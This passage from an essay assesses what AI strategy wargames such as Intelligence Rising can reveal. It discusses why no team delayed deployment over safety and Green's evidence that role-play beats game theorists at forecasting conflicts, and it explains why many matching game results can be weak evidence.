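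Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, came up often. In about a third of the most recent games, Chinese forces seized its chip factories, which slowed the American companies but rarely decided the game. How much it slowed them depended on the facilitators' assumption, taken from the news, that a new factory in Arizona would be producing chips by 2026 or 2027. They later noted that the factory might not open until 2028, in which case losing Taiwan would hurt more than it did in the games. This error is fairly harmless because an outsider can find and correct it.

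Treaties to slow AI down or build it jointly were rare. When players agreed on one, at least one team with many researchers usually broke it. The facilitator's optional secret question about cheating may have contributed to this. The facilitators say players found cheating easier or harder depending on how much effort had gone into inspection, but that link was also part of the rule on cheating.

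### The decision to deploy

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all the games.

The choice of players can't easily explain this. Many of them knew and cared about AI risk, and the company teams often spent early turns telling governments how important safety was. If anything, such people would probably be more cautious than a typical executive.

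The rules are a better explanation. In the last turn, a team that waits cannot win, and losing to a rival counts as a loss just as a catastrophe does. If a team thinks its AI is 60% likely to be safe, it has a 60% chance of winning if it deploys and none if it waits. By the same reasoning, it should deploy even if the AI is only 5% likely to be safe. The head of a real company would have to weigh coming second in a market against a catastrophe that might kill her and her family.

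Wargames may also favour action in general. The experimenters who wrote about their AI players in War on the Rocks warn that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards doing something. One reason may be that people who have given up an afternoon to play don't want to spend it waiting.

Some groups did pause earlier, before anyone had built AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these pauses gave players time to check safety and often led to better endings, but add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. A team that pauses with several turns left can still win, so the rules may explain why groups paused early but refused to later. The pattern also fits a plausible claim about real companies, that stopping gets harder as the prize gets closer, and the 43 games do not show which explanation is right.

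A designer could test this by changing the scoring and hiding when the game will end. Half the groups could play by the existing rules, while the other half are told that a catastrophe scores far worse than second place and that the facilitator will not announce the last turn. If the groups with the new rules still never delay, the pattern deserves more attention. If half of those groups delay, the original result was mostly due to how the game ends.

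The better endings after a pause are not independent evidence that pausing works, because the game's rules penalize teams that deploy without enough safety research. A group that takes time to finish that research has better odds by design.

### Whether players change

In the experience of Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Intelligence Rising helped players to accept that AI could transform society and to discuss ideas that might otherwise have seemed too speculative for work-related events. Players also became humbler about strategy after other teams ruined their plans, gained more sympathy for the people whose roles they played, and took cybersecurity and computing power more seriously.

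Nobody can tell from the facilitators' impressions how many players changed, by how much, or whether the change lasted until the following week.

Players may also change what they discuss without changing what they believe. In the first turns, especially in games played before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, they mostly discussed privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. In later turns, they discussed catastrophic risks. But by then the technology in the story had advanced, and a player whose rival is about to build AGI will talk about AGI even if they privately consider the scenario absurd.

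The best-documented changes of mind are the facilitators' own. They became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, as long as Western countries kept their independence, because they considered this far better than a global catastrophe. Each had run at least 15 games by then, but they had also done other research on AI during four years of rapid progress in the technology, so it is hard to say how much the games contributed.

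The article promises a separate evaluation based on surveys and interviews with players. An earlier draft by Gruetzemacher and his co-authors names Lara Mani as the evaluation's lead author. Mani helped to develop the online version of the game, so her evaluation would not be fully independent, but it would be clearly better evidence than impressions. A short search in October 2026 found neither the evaluation nor any before-and-after survey from 2025 or 2026 of people who had played governments or AI companies in a game about advanced AI.

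AI games may well change the people who play them, but so far their organisers have published little evidence of this beyond their own observations and some players' comments. The nearest substitutes are surveys of World Climate players and of the Australian students who built election bots. Neither shows whether an official who has played an AI game will write a better emergency plan.

### Predicting decisions by acting them out

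The most useful evidence on what we can learn about the future from games comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green, whose role-play experiments used real conflicts that had already ended.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with a story about Contact Energy, an electricity company in New Zealand. In 1999 the government divided the rest of its former monopoly into three companies, and Contact wanted to know how these new competitors would behave. Contact's executives played the competitors' managers in simulated trading sessions. The results contradicted the executives' beliefs about the market, so the executives ignored them. One of Contact's managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

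Companies probably talk less about role-plays that predicted the wrong outcome, so Green tested the method on six real conflicts. Participants read a description of a conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. Some just thought about the conflict, some were experts in game theory (the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do), and others acted out the conflict in roles.

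People who only thought about the conflicts made 207 forecasts, of which 28% were right. The 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts, of which 37% were right. The role-plays involved 933 people and produced 158 forecasts, of which 64% were right.

Erev and colleagues, and separately Goodwin, soon objected that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green looked up which real conflicts game theorists had tried to predict and added three new cases of similar types. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines these with the five earlier cases in which the parties had interacted. Green disguised the names and, for the new cases, excluded anyone who recognised the real events. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

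| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Students in role-plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand money from their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
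| Managers disagree about an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-plays beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen only one time in 256. Experience did not help the game theorists, since those with less than five years of it were right 38% of the time and those with more experience were right 29% of the time.

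Few people expect this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong asked audiences how accurate each method would be. The median guess among 77 usable replies was 50% for game theorists and 40% for students in role-plays.

Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a method called structured analogies, in which forecasters compare a conflict with similar past cases. They were right 45% of the time, better than unaided experts but worse than role-play. Good analogies for AI are scarce, which makes role-play relatively more attractive.

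Role-play may work because people see a situation differently once they have a side. Green cites an experiment in which participants read identical material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgement. Those told to represent the complainant gave different estimates from those told to represent the defendant, and each side read the material in its own favour. Someone who only thinks about a conflict has to imagine this bias, but role-players have it and face others with the opposite bias.

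### How far Green's results carry over to AI

Most of this evidence comes from Green and Armstrong. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong's comment on the first study, argues that the study's design favoured the game theorists, so role-play's real advantage is probably larger. He may be right, but he had worked on role-play forecasting and supplied three of the conflicts. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, and a team with no stake in the method should repeat the test with new conflicts.

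A blog review, *forecasting decisions in conflict* (2014), points out that Green studied small groups in which everyone had a lot at stake. It raises the question of whether role-play would work as well with ten or more countries, some of which care much more than others. A negotiation about AI fits that description fairly well.

The form of the question matters even more. Green's participants chose from a short list that included the right answer, and guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Nobody can give the players of an AI game a list that is certain to contain what will happen in 2032. Green's study also described real situations, while the designer of an AI game has to invent one.

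AI games also involve a series of decisions. Suppose a game has five important decisions, and players have a 62% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.62⁵, or about 9%. The real chance may be lower, because after one wrong decision the players are responding to a situation that won't occur.

Green's results therefore support some AI games much more than others. A role-play may well be better than a panel of experts at predicting whether a company would hand over its model if the government ordered it to next month. That question involves a few parties with a lot at stake, one decision, and facts that people can look up. The question of how the AI race will end has none of these features.

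### The players' reasons

A game may show how people reason even if it cannot predict a whole future. In *Might wargaming be another instance*, Ellison and Shepherd (2025) describe wargames as thought experiments in which players form a mental model of the situation and use it to decide what to do. On this account, an insight from a game is valid if the players' decisions faithfully reflect their mental models. Whether a decision succeeds matters less, partly because a good decision can fail because of a bad dice roll.

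Ellison and Shepherd also doubt that consistent decisions prove much. Different players may make the same decision for different reasons, and the same player may decide differently on another day. For example, two teams playing China might both attack an American laboratory, one because it fears American domination and the other because the game ends in ten minutes. A note-taker who records only "China attacks" will count both as evidence for the same conclusion. Asking each team to write down its reason before the facilitator announces the result takes little extra work.

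This approach suits AI games fairly well, but even a perfect record of the players' reasoning shows only how the players think. To learn about a president from it, we need some reason to believe the president thinks the same way.

Ellison and Shepherd set two conditions that are awkward for AI games. They want players to know the rules before they decide, because otherwise the result may depend on the facilitators' whims. Intelligence Rising meets this condition for research, but the facilitator has to judge most other actions on the spot. Ellison and Shepherd also consider incompatible goals essential because they make players try harder. In a game about AI, that condition would settle one of the main questions in advance. Governments that all want to avoid losing control of AI share at least one goal, and a designer who removes it will learn nothing about whether they can cooperate.

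### Why five matching games can be weak evidence

Even when several groups reach the same ending, the real world might not. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a sponsor wants to know whether a country losing an AI race would attack the country in the lead. Before the games, the sponsor thinks an attack is as likely as not. Five groups play, and all five attack.

Suppose each group has a 70% chance of doing what real leaders would do, and the groups make mistakes independently. If real leaders would attack, the chance of five attacks is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If they would not, it is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Five attacks are therefore about 69 times as likely if real leaders would attack, and the sponsor should now be 99% sure that they would.

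There is an even chance that all the players have picked up the idea that the losing side attacks from the same articles. If so, every group will attack, whatever real leaders would do.

- If real leaders would attack, the chance of five attacks is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.168, or 58%.
- If they would not, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.002, or 50%.

These chances are almost equal, so the sponsor has learned very little from the five games and should be only 54% sure that real leaders would attack.

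| Groups that play, all of which attack | Sponsor's confidence if groups are independent | Sponsor's confidence if players may share the idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 57% |
| 5 | 99% | 54% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 51% |

In the last column, the sponsor's confidence falls as more games give the same result. Ten independent groups that are each right 70% of the time would rarely all agree, so ten matching results suggest that the players had the same idea before they arrived. Results with some disagreement would be more convincing. If four groups attacked and one refused, the refusal would rule out a shared idea in this example, and the sponsor should be 93% sure that the majority was right.

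The example simplifies real groups, whose players may share an idea without always acting on it, and nobody knows the right percentages. But it fits the 43 games uncomfortably well, because most of their players came from similar circles and all of them played under the same three facilitators. The same problem appeared in Green's experiments, where only four of the 14 role-plays about the Dutch artists ended in the decision that the parties actually made. Another hundred with similar students would probably have made the wrong answers look more certain.

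### What repeated games can add

Repetition is still useful if the groups differ in ways that matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to build their own AI role-plays and compare the results, and to run games in other parts of the world and with other kinds of players. If Chinese officials, American army officers and Brazilian economists all attack the leader, shared reading is a much less likely explanation. The designer can also ask players before the game how they expect an AI race to end, because an attack is better evidence if the group expected peace than if it expected war.

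Some wargamers want to run games as controlled experiments. The War on the Rocks experimenters report that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed do not meet this standard. Typically, the organisers ran only a few games, did not control the important variables and did not calculate whether chance could explain the result. The experimenters accept that full control is impossible with human players, whose backgrounds differ and whose moods change from day to day. For games with AI players, they suggest comparing models from different companies to find each one's biases.

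No number of controlled runs can show that real leaders would behave like the players. The experimenters say a game with AI players needs calibration against something outside the model to show this, and games with human players need it just as much.

Green's method is one way to do this. A designer could take a past dispute between a government and a technology company, disguise the names, and have ten groups play it with the AI game's facilitator and rules. If seven groups reach the real decision, the designer has some basis for the 70% assumed in the example above. If all ten reach the same wrong decision, the designer has found a bias in the players, the rules or the facilitator before anyone uses the game to advise a minister.

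The test would cost as much as ten ordinary sessions, and ten groups give only a rough estimate. People who work in AI would recognise most well-known disputes in their field, so the designer may have to use one from telecommunications or nuclear power, where the players are less likely to know how it ended.
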